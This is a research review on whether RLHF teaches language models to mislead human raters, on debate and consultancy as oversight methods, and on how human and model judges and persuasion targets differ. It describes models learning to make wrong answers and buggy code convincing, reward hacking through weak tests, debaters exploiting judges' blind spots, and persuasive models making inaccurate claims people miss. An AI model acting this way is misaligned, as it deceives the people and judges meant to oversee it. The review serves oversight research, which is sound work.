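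The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (short named blocks that each do one job) and more branches and loops. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.1 percent of the full set of tests, while the trained model's passed 32.6 percent. The rater could follow the untrained model's program and saw that it failed to handle one condition. The rater couldn't follow the trained model's program, so they wrote three tests for it, and it passed them all.

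Raters also took a shortcut by looking for lines likely to fail in unusual cases, such as code that reads the item before the first in a list. The trained model wrote fewer such lines. In a program for selling cinema tickets, the untrained model made that mistake and a rater caught it. The trained model's version had no such line and passed all five of the rater's tests, but was still wrong.

### People did the measuring and an automatic score did the training

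In every setting, the experiment used an automatic score instead of human raters during training, and wrong answers still became more convincing to people. Automating the training signal does not help if the automatic rater reproduces people's errors.

Misleading people this way is also harder than exploiting a score, because the policy receives the training score thousands of times but gets no feedback from the people who later judge it. In earlier research, many policies learned to raise their scores in ways any reader would notice, such as by writing barely readable summaries. In this experiment, the tricks that worked on the automatic score also worked on people who had not rated anything in training.

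Measuring this effect required people, because neither the training score nor the answer key could have shown that people now accepted 65 or 70 percent of the wrong reading answers. Wen and colleagues add that developers who check a few outputs by hand may not notice the problem, because the same outputs can mislead them too.

The experiment used no model judges, so it shows a failure that occurs with human evaluators but leaves open whether it would also occur with model judges.

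### The missing stories

The most serious challenge to the experiment concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and concluded that much of the effect may come from bugs. Their critique began as a LessWrong post in December 2025 and later appeared at ICLR, the machine learning conference that had published the original paper. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training.

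Chandna and colleagues found two problems with the reading task. First, the reward models never saw the story. They received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Second, the policy saw only the beginning of the story, because the code cut the text off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it estimated that 86 to 88 percent lacked the information needed to settle the question.

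A policy in that position can rarely find the right answer, but it can still improve its argument. When the critics repeated the original training, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 percent of its answers. The released starting model already chose B 88.5 percent of the time, which the original researchers had not known. Accuracy in the original experiment was about 52 percent before training and 50 percent after, close to guessing. These results make it hard to argue that the model could have learned to answer correctly but learned to persuade instead.

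The critics also object that the paper does not mention these conditions, which is mostly fair. An appendix table in the original paper does not list the passage among the inputs to the task-specific reward model. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so readers could not have used the table to determine which model received what.

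Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version with the general reward model, giving both it and the policy the full story. Llama 2 cannot process such long texts, so they replaced it with the newer Llama-3.1-8B. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the policy reason before answering, whereas the original had it answer first. Training with the reward model now raised the policy's accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, the opposite of the original result.

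To find out which change mattered, the critics kept the new model and new instructions but shortened the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, as expected, but the original pattern, in which the training score rises while correctness falls, did not return. So the missing text explains why the policy failed to improve, but it cannot fully explain why correctness fell. The choice of model or the instructions must have contributed. This is hard to reconcile with the critics' summary, which attributes the problem entirely to the missing text.

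### What the corrected run leaves open

The critics did not repeat the human study, so their corrected run tests only one part of the original claim, that training with this kind of reward fails to improve correctness. The other part, that training makes wrong answers more convincing, could still be true of the 28 percent of answers that the improved model gets wrong, which nobody has shown to people.

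The run with shortened stories has the same gap. The critics checked whether correctness fell, but unintended sophistry can occur without a fall, so an accuracy curve cannot rule it out.

Higher accuracy would still limit the harm. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 50 to 72 percent, while the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that people accept) rises from 46.7 to 70.2 percent, as it did in the original experiment. Out of 100 answers, people would accept about 23 wrong ones before training and about 20 after, because the model would give fewer wrong answers. The original result looks worse because the number of wrong answers did not fall.

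The critics tested only one of the three settings. They did not rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward model, which has a stronger form of the same defect because its training on human verdicts also left out the stories. A single run took about three days on eight high-end GPUs, which partly explains why they tested only one setting.

### Do missing stories imitate a hurried rater?

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. A reward model without the story imitates a person who has too little time to check a long text for every answer. They had not instructed the policy to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so, and they argued that a flawed reward does not make the result intentional. They defended the shortened stories by noting that common training software cuts long inputs. The largest laboratories may be able to afford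 longer inputs, but many companies cannot.

The argument about hurried raters has some merit, since real raters do judge long answers without checking them. But a hurried rater can still look up one quotation and may find that it was invented. A reward model without the story can't check any quotations, so the policy could invent evidence without risk of being caught. The critics also point out that judges in the debate study, which the original researchers cite as a precedent, had other help, including a tool that marked genuine quotations.

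Shortening the story for the policy is harder to defend. Raters may be short of time, but that is no reason to withhold text from the policy. Doing so doesn't imitate a human weakness, and it removes much of the policy's chance to earn reward by answering correctly. Some chance may still have remained, since training on true correctness did improve the answers to the reading questions. If that run also used shortened stories, the policy must have learned from the minority of questions that could be answered from the opening, or from hints in the wording of the options.

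The corrected run may err in the other direction, because few human raters work under conditions as good as its reward model had. The reward model was given the whole story, and its instructions said that a separate check marks which quotations match the text. Ordinary raters probably fall between the two experiments, with access to the source but too little time to use it properly. Neither experiment trained a policy on ratings made under those conditions.

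### How much survives for each task

A flaw in the training code does not invalidate the measurement for the reading task. The raters had the whole passage, had money at stake and did not know which model they were judging, and they accepted far more wrong answers from the trained model. Each rate is based on about 100 questions. If each question contributed one independent verdict, chance would typically shift the difference between rates by around seven points, so the increases of about 24 points are unlikely to be noise.

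The experiment shows that a policy becomes better at misleading people when it usually lacks the information needed to answer and is rewarded for arguments that nobody checks against the source. This matters because developers may create similar conditions when they ask for answers about documents that a model or its rater does not have in full. The experiment does not show that standard training produced the effect, or what happens when both the model and the rater have the text.

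The programming result is more credible. Chandna and colleagues found truncation here too, but it was milder. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input and lost their endings, and programs could not exceed 384 tokens. The limit on program length might have encouraged dense code, which is one of the features that made the programs hard to check. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

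In the programming experiment, the training signal is also more clearly connected to a real human habit. Raters wrote a few simple tests, the signal rewarded passing a few simple tests, and wrong programs then passed the raters' tests. When the signal used all the tests, the problem largely went away. The main reservations are that there were only ten raters, the statistical result was borderline, and the researchers wrote the human weakness into a rule instead of having a reward model learn it from ratings. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it occurs in practice.

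### No repetition with stronger models or a model judge

Models have improved greatly since Llama 2, but as of October 2026 no published study appears to have repeated the human measurement with a stronger model. Stronger models might mislead people less because they can produce the right answer more often, or they might mislead people more because they write more persuasive arguments and longer programs.

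The more recent *Arctic-SWE* (2026) supports parts of the mechanism. It trained coding agents on the same 4,889 tasks with either the original tests or stricter ones that reject known shortcuts. Each training run set aside tasks once the agent had mastered them. After 250 steps, 40.9 percent of tasks had been set aside with the original tests but only 29.0 percent with the stricter ones, because the original tests had given full reward to some programs that did not fix the bug. So weak tests still reward wrong programs in much larger systems, though this comparison does not show whether such programs would convince a person.

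*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people judged more answers correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. It measures false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is different from the false positive rate. False trust was very high when the explanation only argued for the answer, and lowest when people saw points for and against it. The study varied the explanations but not the model's training, so it supports the idea that one-sided arguments mislead people but doesn't show that training produces such arguments.

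No published test seems to have given the original outputs to a model judge. The closest test in the original paper used a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. This method had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the programming model from this experiment. The result is a reason for caution about automatic detectors in general, but it isn't a test of model judges, which read the argument or program itself.

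GPT-4o's accuracy gives some reason to expect a model judge to do better than the human raters on the reading task. When it checked the shortened stories, with the full versions also available, it picked the right answer for 95 percent of training questions and 92 percent of validation questions. The human raters were wrong more than 40 percent of the time even before the model was trained. A judge as accurate as GPT-4o could reject most of the wrong answers, so its ratings might not show that people accept more of them after training. But GPT-4o did not see the trained model's arguments, which might have persuaded it too.

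There is less evidence on programming. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) had models read wrong programs that had passed weak tests. Even the best of these models was poor at detecting the ones written by models from leading laboratories, though the study presents this as an exploratory observation and used different programs from those the human raters judged. Model judges may therefore share some of the human raters' weakness at judging programs.

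Chandna and colleagues originally planned to study the effect with AI feedback instead of human feedback, and found the flaws while preparing to do so. That follow-up would have shown whether a policy trained on a model's ratings also learns to mislead people. The original paper does not show that a model judge would have missed the effect.

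## People and models judging the same arguments and texts

Several research groups have given people and model judges the same arguments or texts to see whether both make the same mistakes. In the earliest large comparison, the model judges did worse than the human ones, which counts against the idea that persuasive wrong answers fool only people.

### Judges who cannot read the story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that have the evidence can help a judge who lacks it find the right answer. They used questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues also used, with one right and one wrong answer for each. The models that argued could read the whole story, while the judges, both people and models, saw only what those models wrote.

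In the debates, which follow the scheme that Irving and Askell described, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and then the judge picks one. In consultancy, the researchers assign one model an answer, which is wrong in half of the sessions, and the model defends it while the judge asks questions. Consultancy is closer than debate to ordinary rating, in which a person reads one confident answer and nobody presents the other side. In both setups, software marks the quotations that match the story, and the researchers tell judges to trust only those.

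| Accuracy | People | Model judge | People's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% | 24 points |
| Debate | 88% | 76% | 12 points |

People were 12 points ahead of the model judge before either saw any arguments, so some of their lead does not come from resisting persuasion. The lead was the same with debate but twice as large with consultancy, where the judge sees arguments for only one side, as is usual in RLHF.

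The people in this study were better than typical raters. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed best with other people's and who explained their verdicts well. The study therefore compares careful, practiced people with the models of 2024, and hurried crowd workers might have done much worse. The test had only 47 questions.

The model judges also had weaknesses often attributed to human raters. They favored longer arguments, even poor ones. They were overconfident, while the human judges were underconfident. The weaker models in particular often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. Some judges believed quotations that the software had failed to verify, even though they were told not to, much as Wen and colleagues' raters accepted invented statistics.

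Khan and colleagues then made the arguments more persuasive by generating more candidates at each turn and keeping the one a model rated most likely to convince the judge. In consultancy, this made GPT-4-Turbo a less accurate judge, because the selection helped models defending wrong answers more than models defending right ones. This looks like unintended sophistry arising without a human rater. In debate, the selection helped the side with the right answer more, and accuracy rose. However, GPT-4-Turbo both selected and judged the arguments, so the selected arguments may have suited its weaknesses better than a person's.

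### Newer judges that already know the answer

A year later the human lead had disappeared in at least one setting. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people who judged debates about disputed factual claims were right 70.1 percent of the time and GPT-4o 69.8 percent, though they may have been wrong about different claims. The study also tested model judges with human-like personas. The best of these reached 78.5 percent, so a human-like persona did not limit a model to human accuracy.

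*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison with 507 people. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the debate and consultancy conditions, each person chose a statement, saw one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. The model judges in the table received no instructions about what to believe.

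| Accuracy before → after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | not tested |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small model | 72.3% → 47.5% | not tested |

People improved with debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 was still about 21 points more accurate than they were afterwards. Carro and colleagues think the models had less room to improve because the relevant facts were probably in their training data. People started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so anyone who lost faith in a wrong first answer and then guessed would have raised the average. Up to about half of the 16-point gain could have come from such guessing, without anyone recognizing the truth. The percentages imply that 92 people were in the debate condition, too few for their final score of 57.6 percent to be clearly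 better than guessing.

The study also shows that the choice of judge can change a conclusion about a training method. People improved with debate, while consultancy made them more confident but no more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse with both, although its decline with debate was not quite statistically significant. A researcher using only Claude would have seen no reason to prefer debate.

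Carro and colleagues tried to make the model judges more like the human participants by instructing them to hold a true or false belief about the topic. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after it. Its initial answers showed an error like the participants', but the debate did not correct them as it did the participants' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 percent. The prompt told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if they met strong reasons, so some may have been following instructions more than weighing arguments.

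In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyze earlier studies that seemed to show that simple forms of oversight help people. They conclude that people probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Results from 2024 that rank people above models are therefore a poor guide to how people and current models compare as judges.

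### What studies with only model judges can show

Most debate experiments are too large to run with people. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered nine tasks, including mathematics, programming and questions about images, with 128 questions each and about five million model calls. Weaker models replaced human judges because they were cheaper and faster.

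That scale allowed Kenton and colleagues to vary the task and the gap in ability between judge and debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat having the judge answer alone when only the debaters could read an article, but it helped little or not at all when everyone had the same information. In another version, the consultant chose which answer to defend. Correct and incorrect choices then convinced the judges about equally, so a policy trained on their verdicts would be rewarded nearly as much for its mistakes as for its correct answers. When a second model argued against the choice, judges caught more of the mistakes.

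These results describe only the errors of model judges. Kenton and colleagues noted that developers mostly fine-tune models to answer questions directly, so models may be unused to weighing two opposing arguments and may be poor substitutes for human judges. They suggested studies with human judges for comparison.

More recent work has found a form of deference in model judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming and logic problems and a second criticized the solution before a weaker model judged it. In three of five combinations of models, the critic made the judge more accurate, and the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked far less of the work after reading the criticism,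 which it summarized as testimony instead of testing. People also defer to confident sources, but the experiment had no human judges, so it cannot show whether people would defer in the same cases.

The limitation is more serious when judges' verdicts drive training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debaters learn from the verdicts of a weaker model (RLAIF is RLHF with a model in place of the human rater). The researchers believe that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Limiting the length of arguments prevented this but left critics less room to explain subtle errors. Training debaters on a person's verdicts would push them to exploit that person's weaknesses, and a length limit that protects a model might not protect someone who falls for a short, confident claim. The researchers warn that their setup differs in important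 ways from one in which people oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

### Errors that all judges share

Debate can still work if a judge makes random mistakes, because asking again or asking more people will average the mistakes out. If each person has a 30 percent chance of getting a question wrong, independently of the others, a majority of 11 people will be wrong only about 8 percent of the time. But if the wording misleads most people, so that each has a 70 percent chance of error, the majority will be wrong about 92 percent of the time, and adding more people will make the result worse.

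*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), written for the UK AI Security Institute, addresses this second kind of error. Irving also co-wrote the 2019 proposal to study human judges. He treats the human judge as a source of answers for a debate, usually consulted at the end of a long chain of smaller and smaller questions. If the human's answers vary randomly around the truth, the debate needs more samples. If the human is reliably wrong about a question, more samples return the same wrong answer, so the debate has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

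Nobody has a list of the questions on which people are reliably wrong. Irving therefore assumes only that these questions make up at most a small share, ε, of all questions. One debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may pick any set of questions within that share and change the human answers to them however he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument does not depend on people being right about any particular small set of questions. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when such an argument exists.

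Debate could fail even if the assumption is true, because ε may be measured over different questions from the ones debaters raise. People might be wrong about only 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer nearly every dispute towards that 1 percent. In the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when the important questions have no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time can provide better answers in some cases. Failing that, developers could raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly, but this would set ε by what is practical instead of by what is safe.

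A varied jury would help if its members made different mistakes. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris proposes juries of people but warns that combining votes can amplify a bias the jurors share. So far, people seem to gain more from juries than models do. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of people who had seen the same kind of debate, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. No voting method significantly improved the accuracy of model panels, and seven models did no better than three. Model panels gain little because their members tend to make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models scored only 0.06 points higher than the best single judge.

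Model juries also cannot find the errors that people share. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do research under human review, training pressure concentrates their mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Debaters trained against a model judge would instead concentrate their mistakes in that model's blind spots. A developer who removed all of those blind spots would still have no estimate of ε for people.

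### Stories and wordiness

Unlike debate, creative writing has no answer key to show who was wrong, but comparing people and models on the same texts can still reveal a preference that only one of them has. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by models with and without extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs and chose the better story in each. They did not know which model had written which story, so expectations about reasoning models could not sway them. A group of model judges scored the same stories.

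The model judges preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3 percent of pairs, while people gave it 55.2 percent of their votes. For one pair of models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, people slightly preferred the model without the reasoning training, but the judges chose the reasoning model 19 times out of 20. The percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because a judge with a slight but steady preference can choose the same side in nearly every pair. Still, the judges' preference was not slight, since they scored the reasoning models' stories about 0.4 points higher on average on a five-point scale.

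The readers barely agreed with one another either. Any two of them made the same choice about 54 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance, so the human result reflects varied tastes more than a shared judgment. The model judges' preference was partly associated with shorter sentences, but sentence length cannot explain their choices between the DeepSeek models, whose sentences were of similar length. A developer who trained a story-writing model on these scores could see them rise steadily while readers noticed no improvement. This error is the opposite of unintended sophistry, because the model judge rewards something that people do not.

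A second contrast is weaker than it first appears. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and three model judges rate models' behavior, including their verbosity. The correlation between verbosity ratings and word count was .87 for the judges and .44 for people, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose exactly in line with length. This suggests that the judges were mostly reacting to length, while people also responded to something else, such as needless introductions or disclaimers.

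But the human ratings were noisy. People rated only 300 of the 2,500 answers, and when Contreras randomly split their ratings into halves, the halves agreed poorly (estimated reliability .31). At that reliability, even a perfect underlying link to length would produce a correlation of only about .56, the square root of .31. Adjusting for this raises the human correlation from .44 to about .79, not far below the models' .87. Much of the difference may therefore come from having too few human ratings, and it would take a larger sample to show that people and models judge verbosity differently.

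### How a high average can hide the difference

Before the experiment, the researchers chose the story judges whose scores best matched human ratings on 97 older stories, with a correlation of .644. Those stories varied widely in quality, and some came from much weaker models, so a judge could match people's ratings fairly well by separating clearly good stories from clearly bad ones. The stories in the new pairs came from strong models and differed much less in quality. On these pairs, the judges agreed with readers about 65 percent of the time overall, but no more often than chance on the DeepSeek pairs.

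In Contreras's results, people and model judges also agreed fairly well about which models were responsive, with a correlation of .59. But the model judges' ratings correlated much more strongly with the models' own descriptions of their responsiveness (.53) than people's ratings did (.18). The difference only just reached statistical significance, in one test among several, but it shows how two sets of ratings can agree overall while one also reflects something the other does not.

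With wrong answers, the same problem can grow during training. Suppose a developer checks a judge on 200 answers. The judge agrees with people on 190 ordinary answers and disagrees on 10 wrong ones that people find persuasive, so agreement is 95 percent. Training on human ratings then makes persuasive wrong answers more common, until they account for 60 of every 200. Agreement falls to 70 percent, although neither the judge nor the people have changed. A developer who does not repeat the check will still believe it is 95 percent.

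## Persuasion and emotional appeal in people and in models

How persuasion works on people and on models matters if the two judge persuasive wrong answers differently. A persuasion target is a person whose belief someone is trying to change, or a model standing in for that person. Human raters become persuasion targets whenever an output argues for its own answer. Most persuasion experiments concern political opinions, which have no answer key, so they measure how much people change their views and seldom whether they change them towards something false.

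### How researchers measure a change of mind

The basic way to measure persuasion is to ask people what they think, show them an argument, and ask again. Anthropic did this with 3,832 participants for its 2024 study *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words by a person or a model, and rated the claim again. The claims covered topics on which few people have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Three people read each argument, and its score was the average rise in their support. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, scored about as well as arguments other participants wrote in the hope of a bonus.

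Participants may raise their second rating because they guess what the researchers hope to see, or because they answer carelessly, rather than because the argument persuaded them. Anthropic checked for this by showing people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings hardly moved. That rules out random answering, but not eagerness to please, because someone who goes along with the researchers on space policy may still refuse to deny that water freezes at 0°C.

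Larger experiments use a control group that answers the same questions without a persuasive conversation:

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

If the first group ends at 59 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the control group at 50, the effect is 9 points. Because assignment to the groups is random, anything that shifts both groups equally cancels out.

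### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the participant of a given position, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average effect across conditions was 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41 percent more than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

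The researchers found that using ten times more computing power in training made a model about 1.6 points more persuasive, while giving it personal information about the participant added less than one point. How developers trained a model after its initial training could matter more. One version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older version of about the same size.

One of the researchers' own training methods resembles RLHF. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would shift. A second model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. For open models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It also made a small model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The loss of accuracy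 was small, but it occurred even though nobody had rewarded inaccuracy. The replies were selected using a signal learned from human reactions, much like a reward model's score.

Prompting reduced accuracy more. The most persuasive instruction told the model to focus on facts and evidence, and each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Under that instruction, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and prompt would produce an effect of 15.9 points, with about 22 factual claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The average across conditions was about six claims per conversation, 16 percent of them inaccurate.

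False claims do not seem to persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the number of inaccurate claims also had no detectable effect on persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. More likely, a model pressed for more facts supplies more doubtful ones, and people do not penalize it for them.

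### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models and skilled people persuade others. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a model. In the first three, the conversations were about ten UK policy positions, and the control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject.

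| Human persuaders | Their effect | The models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the issues, prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practice against the model and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance.

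The models lost their lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held them to the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the unrestricted models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits cut the models' factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of people and models, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

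Participants could hardly tell which partners were making inaccurate claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the participant's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. People who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned as much as people who heard accurate ones did.

Hackenburg and colleagues identified those errors with an automated system that extracted each claim and looked it up on the web. In the 2025 experiments, a similar system's accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. So a model with a search tool can detect many errors that people miss in conversation. A developer who used one as a judge would learn that the persuader makes false claims, but not that people believe them. A model judge without a search tool might miss the errors too.

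The effects on opinion had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who answered, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. This fading limits how much one conversation can affect an election, but it does little to protect ratings, which people give within minutes of reading the argument.

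Persuasion also affected what people did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Whether a model can replace the persuasion target

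Experiments on this scale are expensive, and some would be unethical, so researchers would like to use a model as the target of persuasion. Anthropic tried this in its 2024 study by having models go through the same steps as the participants. The models' scores did not correlate well with how much people changed their minds.

Anthropic suggested three possible reasons. Models may favor their own arguments over human-written ones when scoring persuasiveness. They may be sycophantic, agreeing with whatever argument they have just read regardless of its quality. Or they may lack the practical understanding of people needed to judge something as complex as persuasion. The study did not test which was responsible.

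A later reanalysis of Anthropic's published data found that people predict one another's responses poorly, which makes a low correlation less meaningful. Among 795 pairs of people who had read the same argument and started with the same level of support, one reader's change of mind explained only about 4 percent of the variation in the other's (R² = 0.042). The two changed by the same amount in 52 percent of pairs, and predictions based on three language models' scores were right 43 to 53 percent of the time. Always guessing "no change" would have been right 65 percent of the time.

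This limits how closely any judge, human or model, can match the ratings. An R² of 0.042 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between two readers. The average of three such readers' ratings has a reliability of about 0.43, by the standard formula for averaging noisy ratings. Even a perfect judge of an argument's typical effect would correlate with that average at only about 0.65, the square root of the reliability. Anthropic's models may have been either poor judges or fair judges of very noisy data.

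Group averages are much less noisy than individual reactions, and they matter more for most purposes. A developer checking whether training has made wrong answers more convincing does not need to predict each reader's reaction. A model target would be good enough if its average reaction rose and fell with people's. Two studies from 2026 compare people and models closely enough to show how far current models are from meeting that standard.

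### Arguments that changed someone's mind

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster publicly marks any reply that changed their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models then played the poster and judged each reply separately.

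Half of the replies had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the posters on 58.9 percent of replies. The researchers express this as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.18

The weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.08. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

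The models also differed greatly in how easily they were persuaded. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 percent of the replies and GLM-4.7 about a third. When the researchers asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster, its figure fell from 80 to 20 percent for the same arguments. Anyone using this model as a persuasion target could conclude that people are gullible or stubborn, depending on the wording of the instructions.

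Longer replies and replies with links were more likely to persuade both people and models. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models. Replies with definite words such as "certainly" were slightly more likely to persuade people, with no detectable difference for models. These are correlations in replies that people chose to write, so other features of the replies may explain them.

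The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. They had to predict each person's verdict from the post alone, and the researchers did not test how well other people could have done this. Other people might also have scored low, since Anthropic's participants predicted one another poorly. But noise in the posters' verdicts should only weaken a pattern. It cannot easily explain why new material helps with people but hurts with models, or why changing the instructions moves a model's acceptance rate by 60 points.

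### People and models with the same starting point

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, gave the models much more information. They asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three ChangeMyView comments, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models then simulated every participant, using the person's first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality scores, along with the same comments.

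On average, the final ratings of five of the six models were close to those of the people they were simulating, with no detectable bias in either direction. This is the best evidence here for using a model as a target, but errors on one topic partly canceled errors on another in that average. For individual participants, the models' final ratings were off by between 0.64 and 0.90 points on average, on a scale that spans only four points.

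The models also changed their answers more often than people did, and in smaller steps. People tended either to keep their first rating or to move a long way. For example, suppose 100 people disagree with a claim. After reading an argument, 15 of them move two points to "agree" and the rest don't move. In a simulation of the same group, 30 models move one point to "neutral". The average shift is 0.3 points in both cases, but 15 people now agree with the claim and none of the models do. If a rater's agreement counts as approval, the simulation would miss all 15 approvals.

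The models' rankings of the comments had almost no correlation with people's. This was partly because people disagreed about which comments were convincing, while each model gave similar rankings whoever it was simulating. A policy trained on such a model's preferences would learn to produce one type of argument, which might persuade some people but not others.

The models' accuracy depended on being given the first rating. When they had to guess that rating from the demographic and personality details, they placed too few people at the extremes, and all six then got the final ratings wrong. Leaving those details out made no consistent difference. Pohl and colleagues warn that longer simulations may drift, because each round starts from the opinions the model produced in the round before. That problem would affect a simulated conversation more than a single verdict on one answer.

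Both studies used general-purpose models with instructions to imitate a person. Simulators that researchers fit to data on human belief change might do better.

### A claim of agreement with people

Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Persuade Me if You Can*, which proposes an automated test in which one model argues for a claim and another reports its agreement on a scale of 1 to 5 throughout the conversation. The score is the change in agreement as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. If the second model moves from 2 to 4, it has risen two of a possible three points, so the score is 0.67. The claims include 961 matters of opinion and 817 false answers to factual questions.

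The researchers say their results align closely with human judgments, and they offer two comparisons with people. In one, three Claude models ranked in the same order of persuasiveness as in Anthropic's human study. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a test with no validity would match the human order by chance a sixth of the time.

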